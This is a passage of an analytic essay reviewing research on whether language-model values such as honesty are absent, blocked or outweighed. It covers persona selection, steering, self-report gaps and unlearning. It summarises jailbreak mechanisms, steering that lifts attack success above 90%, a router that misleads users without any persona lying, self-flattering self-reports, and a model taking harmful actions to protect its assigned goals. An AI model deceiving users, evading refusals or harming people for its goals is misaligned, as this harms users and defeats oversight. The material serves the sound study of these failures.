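Her account also allows for failures in which no value is missing or blocked. Two agents with identical dispositions can act differently because one has misread the situation. If a model treats a sincere question about a share as another line in the story, its honesty may be intact but not triggered. The remedy would be to make the situation clearer.

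### The network, the character and the conversation

The swindler example also raises the question of whether honesty is supposed to belong to the network or to a character it produces. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a network learns in pretraining to produce many characters, much as a novelist does, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users mostly talk to. They are wary of attributing beliefs and values to the network, but they think it is as sensible to attribute them to the Assistant as to a character in a story.

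Part of their evidence is that the Assistant sometimes talks like a person in ways that training is unlikely to have rewarded. For example, a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer. Researchers have also found that networks use many of the same internal representations for the Assistant as for characters in ordinary text.

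Marks and colleagues don't know how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is like an alien creature that has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. In between, it might have a simple mechanism, a *router*, that selects which character to produce.

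They give an example of how a router could deceive people without any character lying. Suppose a network can produce Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who only knows about events up to 2020. Developers then train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to produce an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would sincerely say he doesn't know, and the user would still be misled. Anyone who looked for blocked honesty in Alice or Bob wouldn't find it, because both are honest and the fault is in the switching between them.

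Whether honesty is blocked or missing in the swindler case also depends on what the honesty belongs to. If it belongs to the network's weights, the order to play a swindler may mask it. If it belongs to the Assistant and the swindler has replaced the Assistant, the swindler lacks the value. The Assistant's honesty isn't blocked in that case, just as Hamlet's melancholy isn't blocked when the actor plays Falstaff. But the Assistant may still be there, playing the swindler as an actor would. It should then drop the part when the user sincerely asks whether to buy the share, and if it doesn't, something may well be blocking its honesty.

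Marks and colleagues describe another obstacle that could block a character's value. Researchers have found strings of near-gibberish that get models to comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues think the string interferes with the network's ability to portray the Assistant, as if someone had changed a character's behaviour by getting the author drunk. It is hard to believe the alternative, that the network portrays the Assistant as a character whom gibberish can persuade.

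Some evidence suggests that the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes for other speakers. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide which task to give it. Heads means a probability problem about dice, and tails means a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and the model continues it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference for the pleasant task held across 50 versions that varied the tasks and the side of the coin. The pretrained model that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was built from typically gave each side about 50%.

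So the preference came from later training, but it affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. The network itself might have acquired the preference, the Assistant's traits might carry over to other characters, or the network might have learned to tell stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues don't think the result shows which explanation is right.

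The main weakness of the persona selection model is that it can accommodate a lot of evidence that seems to contradict it. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the sum was correct, answered no, then apologised and said yes. Few people would do this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the response was a poor portrayal of someone who is both knowledgeable and inclined to say no to such questions. That may be right, but if every failure to behave like a character counts as a poor portrayal of one, it is hard to see what would count against the theory.

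### How much comes from the prompt?

Some of a model's tendencies are stable in the sense that it gives the same answer again and again. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models more than 2,300 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to press a sister who has just lost her job to repay $500, and collected 20 answers to each dilemma from every model. Even when people were almost evenly split on what to do, the models mostly repeated the same recommendation more than 90% of the time. However, the instructions encouraged them to commit to one course of action. The wording was also the same each time, so the result shows less than Zare asks for.

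In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's tendencies survive a change of persona. They gave five language models from 2025 five personas each: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. Each of the 25 combinations answered questions and judged pairs of answers from the others against a written list of values. The models weren't told that their answers would be judged, or whose answers they were judging.

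Chang and colleagues then gave more say to the judges that had scored well themselves:

*t_j = sum over i of (t_i × T_ij)*

Here t_j is the score of combination j, and T_ij measures how much judge i favours j's answers. The scores are defined in terms of one another, and the equations together determine them uniquely up to a common scale.

The persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores and the language model explained 21%. This supports Chang and colleagues' conclusion that models have dispositions that persist across prompts, but it doesn't mean that 79% of a model's values come from its prompt, because the shares depend on what the researchers chose to compare. If the personas had moved the scores half as far, their variance would have been a quarter as large, and the language models' share would have risen from 21% to just over half. The two shares also add up to 100%, so if the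 Taoist persona shifts one model's scores more than another's, that difference must be included in one of them.

In another experiment, Chang and colleagues compared how loving the answers were from three versions of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The ordinary version scored 1426. A version that another team had fine-tuned on a description of a loving character scored 1573, and a version that only had the description in its prompt scored 1579. Only the fine-tuned version has the value in its weights, but the prompted version scored almost the same, so you can't tell from average behaviour whether a value is a standing one.

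A value that comes from the prompt can still be blocked, but it exists only in the conversation. If a prompt describes a loving character and a later message orders the model to insult everyone, the description is still there, and the order may be preventing it from affecting the model's behavior. Deleting the description would remove the value.

### Trained and prompted values inside the model

Trained and prompted values might differ inside a model even if they look alike in its behavior. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in several open models, using ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including benevolence, achievement and security. They collected the models' answers to real users' questions, both with no instruction about values and with an instruction to hold one of the ten. For each value and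 condition, they took the average internal activity during answers that expressed the value and subtracted the average during answers that didn't. This gave a "trained" direction and a "prompted" direction for each value.

The two directions partly overlapped for each value. To isolate what was unique to one direction, Han and colleagues subtracted the part of it that ran along the other. For example, if the trained direction were (3, 4) and the prompted direction were (5, 0), the part to subtract from the trained direction would be (3, 0), leaving (0, 4).

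They then steered the models with each direction and measured how much more strongly the models expressed the value. The results below are for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over ten values and five languages.

| Direction added | Change on a six-point questionnaire | Change in free answers, scored out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Trained, without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
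| Prompted, without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

With the overlap between the two directions removed, the prompted direction kept most of its effect on the questionnaire, while the trained direction lost most of its effect. In free answers, both lost about half. So the shared part seems to matter a great deal for expressing a value, and the prompted direction's extra strength may be related to answering questionnaires. Steering with the trained directions also produced more varied wording, while steering with the prompted ones tended to make the model repeat words such as "achievement" and "goals".

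The difference between the prompted and trained directions was similar for all ten values, so Han and colleagues suspected that it related to following instructions in general. They tested this by adding the average difference to models that had received harmful requests and system prompts urging them to comply. On one set of requests, the attacks' success rate rose from 13.3% to 97.2% against Llama 3.1 8B and from 27.0% to 89.0% against Qwen2.5-7B.

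The weights didn't change, so the models kept whatever basis they had for refusing, and the added direction stopped it from showing in their answers. This is roughly what a mask would look like inside a model, so instruction-following plausibly blocks a trained value when a user orders a model to play a swindler. But Han and colleagues chose how strongly to apply the direction, and an ordinary order may not have the same effect.

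Their directions may also have less to do with values than the name suggests. Another language model sorted the answers by whether they expressed a value, and an answer can express benevolence even if benevolence influenced no choice. They also steered models as they answered dilemmas that set values against each other, which comes closer to testing whether a model weighs its values, but a language model judged those written answers too.

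### Over a long conversation

A standing value should last at least as long as a conversation. Zare cites Kovač and colleagues (2024), who found that the values models express become less stable as conversations get longer. They measured rank-order stability, which is high when those who score above others on a value in one context also do so in the next. Marks and colleagues report a related finding by Lu and colleagues (2025), who identified a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how closely a model resembles the Assistant. Some conversations, including emotional ones, could push models away from the Assistant end of this direction, and their behaviour also became less like the Assistant's.

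Zare takes results like these to suggest that a persona is a setting that people can adjust, not a commitment that maintains itself. That seems a fair description of the persona. But a conversation doesn't change the weights, so a model that has drifted away from honesty after 200 messages hasn't lost anything its weights contained. If it is honest again at the start of the next conversation, the long one may have been blocking its honesty, as drink keeps Aristotle's drunk man from using what he knows. Or training may have taught it to be honest only in short conversations, which would also explain why it is honest at the start of a new one.

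## What do gaps between a model's stated values and its actions show?

Suppose someone asks a model, in a new conversation, whether it would recommend a worthless share to stay in character. It answers that it would never put a role above a user's savings. In another conversation, while it is playing a swindler, a user sincerely asks about the share and it tells him to buy.

Economists have long distinguished the preferences people state from those their choices reveal. Gu, Wang and Han note in *Alignment Revisited* (2025) that stated preferences tend towards ideals and socially acceptable answers. In a model, a gap between stated and revealed preferences has several possible explanations. The model may lack the value and only imitate it in what it says. It may have the value, as it says, but something blocked or outweighed it when the user asked. Or the model may have misread his question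 as part of the story. The two conversations would read the same in every case.

### Whom is the statement about?

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether a model's account of itself is really about that model. They measured the behaviour of nine models on nine evaluations, running three of the models both with and without reasoning. In one evaluation, the model answers an exam question correctly, a user pushes back, and the researchers record how often the model gives in on each subject. They then asked each model to predict its own rates.

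When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did, which is close to zero. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. When Blandfort and Pawar showed them the same questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. Averaging other models' predictions about themselves raised it to 0.35. So the answers contained some information, but it was about AI assistants in general. Asking a model about itself mostly made the answer more flattering. From a description alone, the models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

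A gap between a model's stated values and its actions is roughly what we'd expect if the stated values only mimic real dispositions. A model trained on a lot of text about AI assistants can output "I would not deceive a user" whether or not that is true.

The result doesn't show that the values are missing, though. If most developers train their models to be honest, a generic description of an honest assistant may be true of most models. The correlations also measure whether a model can predict where it is likely to fail, and an honest person may not know which subjects tempt them to lie. On the reward-hacking evaluation, the models may have behaved too much alike for self-knowledge to help, since only about a tenth of the reliable variation was specific to the model. But on two evaluations of agents that had to follow a company's policy, nearly all of it was, and the models still predicted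 themselves poorly.

Other comparisons give similar results. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.09 between models' questionnaire answers and people's ratings of their behaviour. The raters were most consistent about how guarded the models were, and the correlation for that trait was −0.14. Taubenfeld and colleagues also gave questionnaires to the models they tested on everyday dilemmas. The models often endorsed thinking before acting, but then recommended the impulsive course to users.

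A match between a model's statements and its actions can also be misleading. If the questionnaire and the task are in the same conversation, the model may act on what it said only because the words are still in its prompt. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, distinguish this priming from a common cause, where a stable feature of the model shapes both the statement and the act. They asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards specific behaviours, then tested those behaviours in either the same conversation or a new one.

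When a model stated its values and was tested in the same conversation, the correlation between its statements and actions was 0.67 for honesty and 0.47 for sycophancy. In separate conversations, the correlation persisted for honesty but largely disappeared for sycophancy. The sycophancy correlation therefore came mainly from the model imitating its earlier statement. The honesty result is better evidence of a standing disposition, but the test measured only how a model handled its own stated confidence, which is a small part of honesty. The separate conversations also had matching system prompts, which could produce a correlation on their own.

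On a test of implicit bias, a model tended to produce more stereotypes when it reported a stronger intention to avoid them, even within one conversation (a correlation of −0.59).

### A value named and then left out

Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, so observers can read a statement made much closer to the act. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) used this reasoning to look for the point at which a stated value is lost. It extended *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025), which found low agreement between the values that older models stated and the actions they chose.

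Rakshit and colleagues collected 4,941 scenarios in which someone asks for advice. For each scenario, a model stated whether its advice should encourage each of Schwartz's ten values, discourage it or stay neutral. It then wrote one reply immediately and another after four steps of written reasoning. A second language model labelled the values that each text encouraged or discouraged. The agreement score compares these labels with the model's stated positions and is 1 if they always match. The table gives the scores on the same 500 scenarios.

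| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning lowered agreement in three of the four models and raised it slightly in Gemini-3-Flash. These changes are small compared with the gap without reasoning, so reasoning isn't the main source of the gap.

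Rakshit and colleagues compared GPT-4o's reasoning with its replies. If achievement appears in the reasoning in 100 scenarios and in the reply in 40 of them, it has a *survival* rate of 40% and a *suppression* rate of 60%. Suppression was high for self-oriented values such as stimulation, power and achievement. Security and universalism survived more often.

The measure counts a value as "suppressed" when the model's reasoning mentions it but its reply doesn't. This doesn't establish that the model has the value, or that anything blocked it. Suppose a user asks whether to accept a promotion that would take her away from a sick parent. The model's reasoning mentions achievement but concludes that the parent matters more, and its reply advises her to stay without mentioning her career. Achievement counts as suppressed, even though it was outweighed rather than blocked. It would also count as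 suppressed if the reasoning had mentioned it only to dismiss it, or if the reply had been too short to cover everything.

Rakshit and colleagues suggest that training for socially acceptable replies may filter out the self-oriented values. That filter could be masking values the model still has. But the model may equally have recognised that power was relevant to the user's problem without ever being disposed to give power any weight.

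Their attempts at repair are more informative. They had other programs edit GPT-4o's reasoning until it fitted the stated values better, then let GPT-4o write its reply. Agreement was 0.444 after two rounds of editing, compared with 0.432 for unedited reasoning. If faulty reasoning had been the obstacle, removing it should have helped more than that. Rewriting the reply itself raised agreement from 0.451 to 0.577. But, as with the fact-checking program described earlier, the output improves whether or not the model has the value. (The rewriting system also used the same labelling procedure that produced the scores, although human judges preferred its replies in about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties.)

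### Right information, wrong move

In ordinary conversation, it is hard to tell how a model understood the situation, so a misreading is hard to rule out. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a setting simple enough to check the model's understanding. The open model gpt-oss-20b moved around a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text, where it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The values here are task values, such as preferring one square to another, not moral ones.

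Okcu and colleagues first trained probes to read three things from the model's internal activity: where it was, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. Together these gave a probability for each possible state of the game, which they treated as the model's belief. They then inferred its values from its moves, by finding the values of the resulting states that would make those moves most likely. Finally, they calculated the *regret* of each move, meaning how much value it lost compared with the best move available. Since the model might be unsure of its state, they averaged the regret over the states it might be in and split the average into two parts:

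*expected regret = belief–action gap + value of perfect information*

Suppose the model believes there is a 60% chance it is on square A and a 40% chance it is on square B. Moving left scores 10 points on A and 0 on B, moving right scores 0 on A and 10 on B, and moving up scores 4 on either. The model moves up. It could have scored 10 if it had known its square, so its expected regret is 6. Given what it believed, its best move was left, which scores 6 on average. The belief–action gap is the 2 points it lost by moving up instead, and the other 4 points of regret come from not knowing its square.

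Over 3,194 decisions, the model's expected regret was 0.681 when the researchers forced it to move without reasoning, and the belief–action gap made up 0.467 of that. After reasoning, the regret fell to 0.582 and the gap to 0.268, while the remainder, the value of perfect information, rose from 0.214 to 0.314. So after reasoning, the model's moves fitted its apparent beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become vaguer. On states they hadn't trained on, the probes identified the model's exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after.

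Okcu and colleagues caution that their measures don't by themselves identify why a decision failed, so the gap alone doesn't show how often something blocks a value. Some of the gap may come from a bad estimate of what the model valued, because the inferred values were poor predictors. With four moves to choose from, they predicted 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after. The probes also can't show that the model used the information they detect.

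Other results from the same study bear more directly on misreading. In three cases, the model walked into a wall although it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues also tracked which move the model favoured as it reasoned. In 682 changes of favourite, the correctness of its reports about its surroundings changed only 14 times, so corrections to those reports explain few of the changes. In the swindler case, misreading would likewise be less likely if the model could report that the user is sincere but still answered in character. The honesty could still be missing, blocked or outweighed.

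The model's favoured move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Nobody has shown that advice forms in the same way, but if it does, some of the values that Rakshit and colleagues found in GPT-4o's reasoning may have appeared too late to influence its advice.

### Losing a conflict and never entering one

The illustration with weights and gates suggested that an outweighed value should still respond to the stakes. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, found something like this in the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts in which the model could keep its goal only by doing the harm.

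They had the model compare the goals with one another and, separately, the harms with one another. This gave each goal a score for importance and each harm a score for severity. They then predicted how strongly the model would lean towards doing the harm:

*lean towards harm = a + b × importance − c × severity*

A fit with only three parameters accounted for about 56% of the variation in conflicts that weren't used for fitting. More severe harms pushed the model towards refusing by roughly the same amount whatever the goal. This is evidence that the model was weighing harm, including in many conflicts where it chose to cause it.

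In the simplest version, the stated choice and the action almost always agreed. The model's next action was harmful about 98% of the time when the transcript contained a one-letter answer choosing the harm, and about 3% of the time when it contained one refusing. Jaipersaud and Creager sometimes inserted these answers themselves, so the agreement may come from priming of the kind Kocielnik and colleagues describe rather than from a lasting preference.

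A gap appeared when the researchers embedded 94 of the conflicts in short stories. Given the same facts, the model chose the harmful action 48% of the time when asked to describe its next action in a sentence, and 74% of the time when asked to carry it out by calling a software tool. A test that relied on descriptions would have made the model look considerably safer than it was.

When the model had to discover the conflict by searching a simulated mailbox, the harmful rate fell to 2.8%. This is weak evidence of restraint, because in 84% of the runs the model neither did the harm nor declined to do it. About one in six of the remaining runs were harmful. In some of the unresolved runs the model may have taken a safe alternative, and in others it may never have got far enough for any value to be tested.

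Researchers had already distinguished between safety training that loses a conflict and safety training that doesn't cover the case. *Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) proposed two reasons why certain prompts get safety-trained models to comply with harmful requests. The first is *competing objectives*, where a prompt exploits a conflict between the model's safety training and something else it learned, such as following instructions. The second is *mismatched generalisation*, where safety training doesn't extend to some kinds of input that the model learned to handle in pretraining.

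Competing objectives correspond roughly to an outweighed value, and mismatched generalisation to a value that is missing for that kind of case. The match is inexact because Wei and colleagues explained failures by the training that produced them, and a given training history can leave a model in more than one of these conditions. For example, a prompt may exploit a conflict between two things the model learned, but if its instructions keep the model from giving the harm any weight, the value is blocked rather than outweighed.

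### A case that looks like absence

Suppose an assistant notices that you always choose doctors who take time to explain your options, and they all happen to have been family doctors. It could conclude that you value a say in your treatment or that you like family doctors, and it couldn't tell which from your choices so far. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) builds a test from cases like this one.

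Researchers showed a model up to 40 choices by an invented user. The user might, for example, always choose a formal option that avoids harm over an informal one that promotes justice, so the value and the style predict the choices equally well. The researchers then swapped the styles and asked the model whether the user would choose the informal option that avoids harm or the formal one that promotes justice.

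Nine models from 2024 and 2025 followed the value only 30% of the time on average, and every one scored below the 50% expected by chance. Showing the models more examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

These are the user's values, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model is itself fair or harmless. It is still relevant because developers also teach values largely through examples. If the honest answers in a training set all have a cautious tone, a model might learn the tone instead of honesty, and seem honest until someone asks for a blunt answer. But the models in this test learned from a prompt, and training may work differently.

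A model that had picked up neither the value nor the style should score about 50%, so the 30% score shows that style strongly influenced the models. The score alone doesn't rule out that the models also picked up the value but gave more weight to style.

The follow-up experiments make it more likely that something was missing rather than blocked. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to go by the deeper value, the rate rose only to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. If the models had identified the value but given more weight to style, the instruction should have changed many more answers. The models did well when told which values the options embodied, so they understood the values in general, but they seem not to have grasped which value explained this user's choices.

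A more direct check would give both options the same style and see whether the models then followed the value. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect overlap between value and style is a worst case, and that predicting from style is sometimes reasonable.

### When the judgement survives

A model that helps with a harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and still not refused. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that several open models represent harmfulness differently from refusal.

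They looked at internal activity at the end of the user's request and again at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. At the end of the request, activity for harmful requests that the model accepted resembled activity for harmful requests that it refused. By the end of the prompt, it resembled activity for harmless requests that the model accepted. The models seem to have detected the harm in both the requests they accepted and those they refused, then processed the two differently.

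Registering harm is different from giving it weight, but Zhao and colleagues have evidence that the two are connected. When they steered the models along the harmfulness direction, the models began to refuse harmless requests, so the representation of harm can contribute to refusals.

Steering along a separate refusal direction had the same effect, so they needed another test to tell the directions apart. They added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

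A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online post about the paper objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer it. They replied that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by producing the words models use to refuse. The name "refusal" therefore slightly overstates what the direction does, but this doesn't undermine its separation from harmfulness.

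Some adversarial prompts weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. This comes close to the earlier description of a blocked value, in which the usual process starts and a later step diverts it. The evidence is incomplete, because steering showed only that the harmfulness signal can lead to refusal on harmless requests, not that this connection was working when the adversarial prompts succeeded. Blocking at that stage also can't explain all of these failures, since *HARC* (2026) describes attacks that suppress the harmfulness signal as well.

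When a model stops acting on a value, it also matters which of its judgements survive. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removed the refusal direction from the open model OLMo-3. The model's refusal rate on the test requests fell from 25% to zero, but its moral judgements hardly changed. One might conclude that the model kept its values and only stopped expressing them.

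But Reblitz-Richardson then tested what the refusals had depended on by swapping parts of OLMo-3's activity between 42 matched pairs of requests. The refusals responded mainly to a narrow signal of harm, and about three quarters of what drove them lay outside the part of the activity that represented moral content. Most of the moral understanding that survived had therefore never produced the refusals, so its survival is weak evidence that a value behind them was blocked. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals seemed to draw on moral content more broadly. If its moral judgement survived a failure to refuse, that would be better evidence of a blocked value.

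## When further training silences a behaviour, is its basis erased?

Fine-tuning stopped the brokerage's model from answering honestly about the share. It may have destroyed whatever produced the honest answers, or it may have left that in the weights. The most exact evidence comes from simpler things than honesty, such as rules of grammar, because researchers can measure what a network does with them separately from what it still represents.

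### A grammar with half its rules deleted

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained small networks on an artificial language. Each sequence starts as a single symbol. Rules replace that symbol with a pair of lower-level symbols, then replace each of those with a pair, and so on for four rounds, which produces 16 visible tokens. In the main experiment, each of the 24 symbols had six alternative pairs at every level. These alternatives are synonyms, much like "begin" and "start". No pair belongs to two symbols, so every sequence has exactly one correct analysis.

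Luo and colleagues pretrained a network on the full language, then deleted three of the six alternative rules for every symbol at every level. They fine-tuned the network on sequences written with only the remaining rules. The fine-tuning added no new rules and did not explicitly penalise the network for using the deleted ones.

The output measure was how often the network used a deleted rule in the 8,192 sequences it wrote at each checkpoint. The representation measure compared the network's internal activity on two versions of a sequence, the original and one with a single pair swapped for a deleted synonym. A similarity near 1 means the network still treats the pairs as synonyms.

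At the start, about half of the rules the network used were omitted from the fine-tuning data. That share soon fell to almost nothing, beginning with the lowest level of the grammar. The similarity stayed close to 1 during this drop and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning. Until then, the network could still use rules it no longer followed in its own output. When the earlier part of a sequence used omitted rules, it predicted the last token almost optimally.

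At this stage the network had stopped using the deleted rules but could still interpret them. When Luo and colleagues gave it first halves that contained deleted rules and let it write the second halves, it wrote them almost entirely with the remaining rules. This test therefore gave no sign that the network had kept a tendency to use the deleted rules.

### Why the representation lasts longer

The explanation lies in how small changes to the weights add up. With the training algorithm that Luo and colleagues used, each step moves a weight by roughly the same amount, set by the *learning rate*, η. If the steps all go in one direction, the weight has moved a distance of ηt after t steps. If the direction varies at random, most of the steps cancel out, and the weight has typically moved only η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a distance d is therefore:

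*d/η for a steady push, and (d/η)² for random drift.*

Suppose d is 100 and η is 1. A steady push takes 100 steps and random drift takes 10,000. If the developer cuts the learning rate to a third, the push takes 300 steps and the drift takes 90,000.

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned at three learning rates (η), the highest ten times the lowest. The time to silence the deleted rules scaled with 1/η, and the time to lose their representation scaled with 1/η². This fits the idea that training pushed the rules out of the output, while their representation wore away through accumulated noise.

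They also changed the training so that it stopped pushing a token down once the token was improbable enough. The model's use of deleted rules then levelled off at a low rate, but the representation decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause the decay. Adding a strong enough pull towards the pretrained weights preserved the representation for the whole run, but the model stopped using the rules just as quickly. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero, could destroy the representation sooner.

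Two models that have stopped showing a behaviour may therefore differ in whether any basis for it remains. The difference may result from how long the developer kept training after the behaviour disappeared, and with what settings.

The surviving representation also made the rules easier to relearn. Luo and colleagues retrained the fine-tuned network on the full language and counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of its choices. At the upper three levels, it reached 45% in fewer steps than a new network, and its advantage was largest at the top level. The lowest level was an exception, because a new network learns it in very few steps, while the fine-tuned network first had to undo the suppression.

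The advantage shrank as fine-tuning went on, and after the longest fine-tuning only the top level was still quicker to relearn. But relearning had started to slow down while a probe could still read the deleted rules almost perfectly. The rules were becoming less and less probable in the meantime, so there was more suppression to undo. Speed of relearning therefore doesn't measure the surviving representation alone. (This part of the study also rests on a single run.)

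### English without French

The gap was much narrower in natural language. Luo and colleagues pretrained a model with 34 million weights on documents that mixed English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French disappeared from its output well before step 100. To find out whether the model still understood French, they compared its internal activity on French sentences with its activity on the same sentences with the words shuffled. A model that has lost the language should represent the two more alike, and the representations began to grow more similar soon after step 100.

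When they reintroduced French before that point, the model recovered it almost immediately. After 1,000 steps of English, recovering French took nearly as long as it took a model that had never seen French to learn it. Results were similar when they removed English instead, and when they paired English with Turkish. In two larger models that write code, they found the same separation only in some cases.

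So in natural language too, a behaviour can stop before its representation decays, but the representation may not last long. The figure of 100 steps can't be assumed to hold for other models, since the scaling with learning rate implies that gentler fine-tuning would widen the gap.

### Restoring a silenced detector

A representation can survive and still be of no use to the model's output. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in a network small enough to trace completely. The network is trained to compress a list of 16 features, most of them absent at any time, into four numbers and then reconstruct the list. Four numbers can't give each feature its own direction, so some features have to share. In the main experiment, two features, A and B, lie in opposite directions along the same line.

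Samanta and colleagues trained the network to stop reporting B but keep reporting the rest. At first they left the *encoder*, which produces the four numbers, unchanged. Each output adds a constant, called a *bias*, to a score computed from the four numbers, then replaces any negative total with zero. Training silenced B largely by pushing its total below zero.

The invented numbers below show how this can hide B and what two possible repairs do. The silenced bias is −0.5. When present, B adds 0.1 to the score and A subtracts 0.1.

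| Input | Total | Silenced output | Output with the bias back at 0 | Output with the minus sign dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | −0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| A only | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Neither | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both repairs make the silent output respond again, but only restoring the bias makes it respond to B. Dropping the minus sign gives the strongest response to A.

The real networks behaved similarly. Samanta and colleagues scored each one by the probability that an input containing B gets a higher B output than an input without it, counting ties as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Across 100 networks, the silenced output scored 0.505 on average, and restoring the one bias they had saved earlier raised this to 0.815. Dropping the minus sign produced plenty of B output, even when the input was empty, but the score was 0.159, far below chance.

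If someone gets the brokerage's model to warn customers off its worthless share, they should therefore also ask it about a sound one, because a model that warns against every share hasn't recovered its honesty.

In these networks there is good reason to say that something blocked the detector. The signal for B was intact, it still pushed the score in the right direction, and an identifiable number kept it from reaching the output. (That number is one of the network's own weights, so whether to call it a mask depends on the dispute over inner obstacles.)

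Recovery failed when training could also change the encoder. Restoring the bias gave a score of only 0.501. A simple probe of the four numbers did little better, at 0.511, but a more flexible one scored 0.722, compared with 0.931 before. So traces of B remained, though even the flexible probe could not detect them after a little noise was added.

The training didn't have to target B to have this effect. When Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs, B's contribution to the four numbers shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025, but it stayed at exactly 0.2 when they removed B from the inputs. This is probably because B was interfering with the other outputs, so training that improved them also weakened B. By analogy, ordinary fine-tuning could gradually erase a silenced value that interfered with other tasks, even if nobody meant to remove it. But these networks have only 16 features and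 fewer than 150 weights, and Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models behave the same way.

### Erased content that came back

Training on other material can also have the opposite effect. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used two-layer networks that recognise logical clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". Anyone who knows how to read the networks' weights can see which clauses they encode.

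Kodama and colleagues erased a clause in three ways. *Gradient ascent* runs training in reverse on the unwanted content. The *task vector* method trains a copy of the network further on that content, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. *Distillation* trains a new network to imitate the old one using only the other content. They tuned each method so that the network stopped recognising the target clause but still recognised the others.

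They then trained the networks further on the other clauses alone. Within 60 passes through the data, the erased clause returned in 46% of the runs that used gradient ascent and 83% of those that used a task vector. It never returned after distillation.

The further training contained no examples of the erased clause, so it can't have taught the clause from scratch. Something in the weights must have preserved it. Gradient ascent and the task vector had indeed hardly changed the pattern that encoded the clause, whereas the distilled network's weights did not resemble that pattern at all. The clause didn't return through random drift either, because the weights moved during recovery almost entirely along the line on which the erasure had moved them. Kodama and colleagues don't yet know why training on other clauses has this effect, or whether it would happen in larger models.

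Recovery after unrelated training is better evidence of a blocked value than recovery after training on the value itself. If the brokerage fine-tuned its model on arithmetic and the model became honest about the share again, the arithmetic is unlikely to have taught it honesty.

### The pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are *elastic*, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They reason that a network has to fit several datasets at once, and that a disturbance does the most damage to its fit with the smallest one. If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as safety training, a small disturbance should affect the results of safety training on the order of a thousand times as much as those of pretraining. They compare this to two springs joined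 end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same force.

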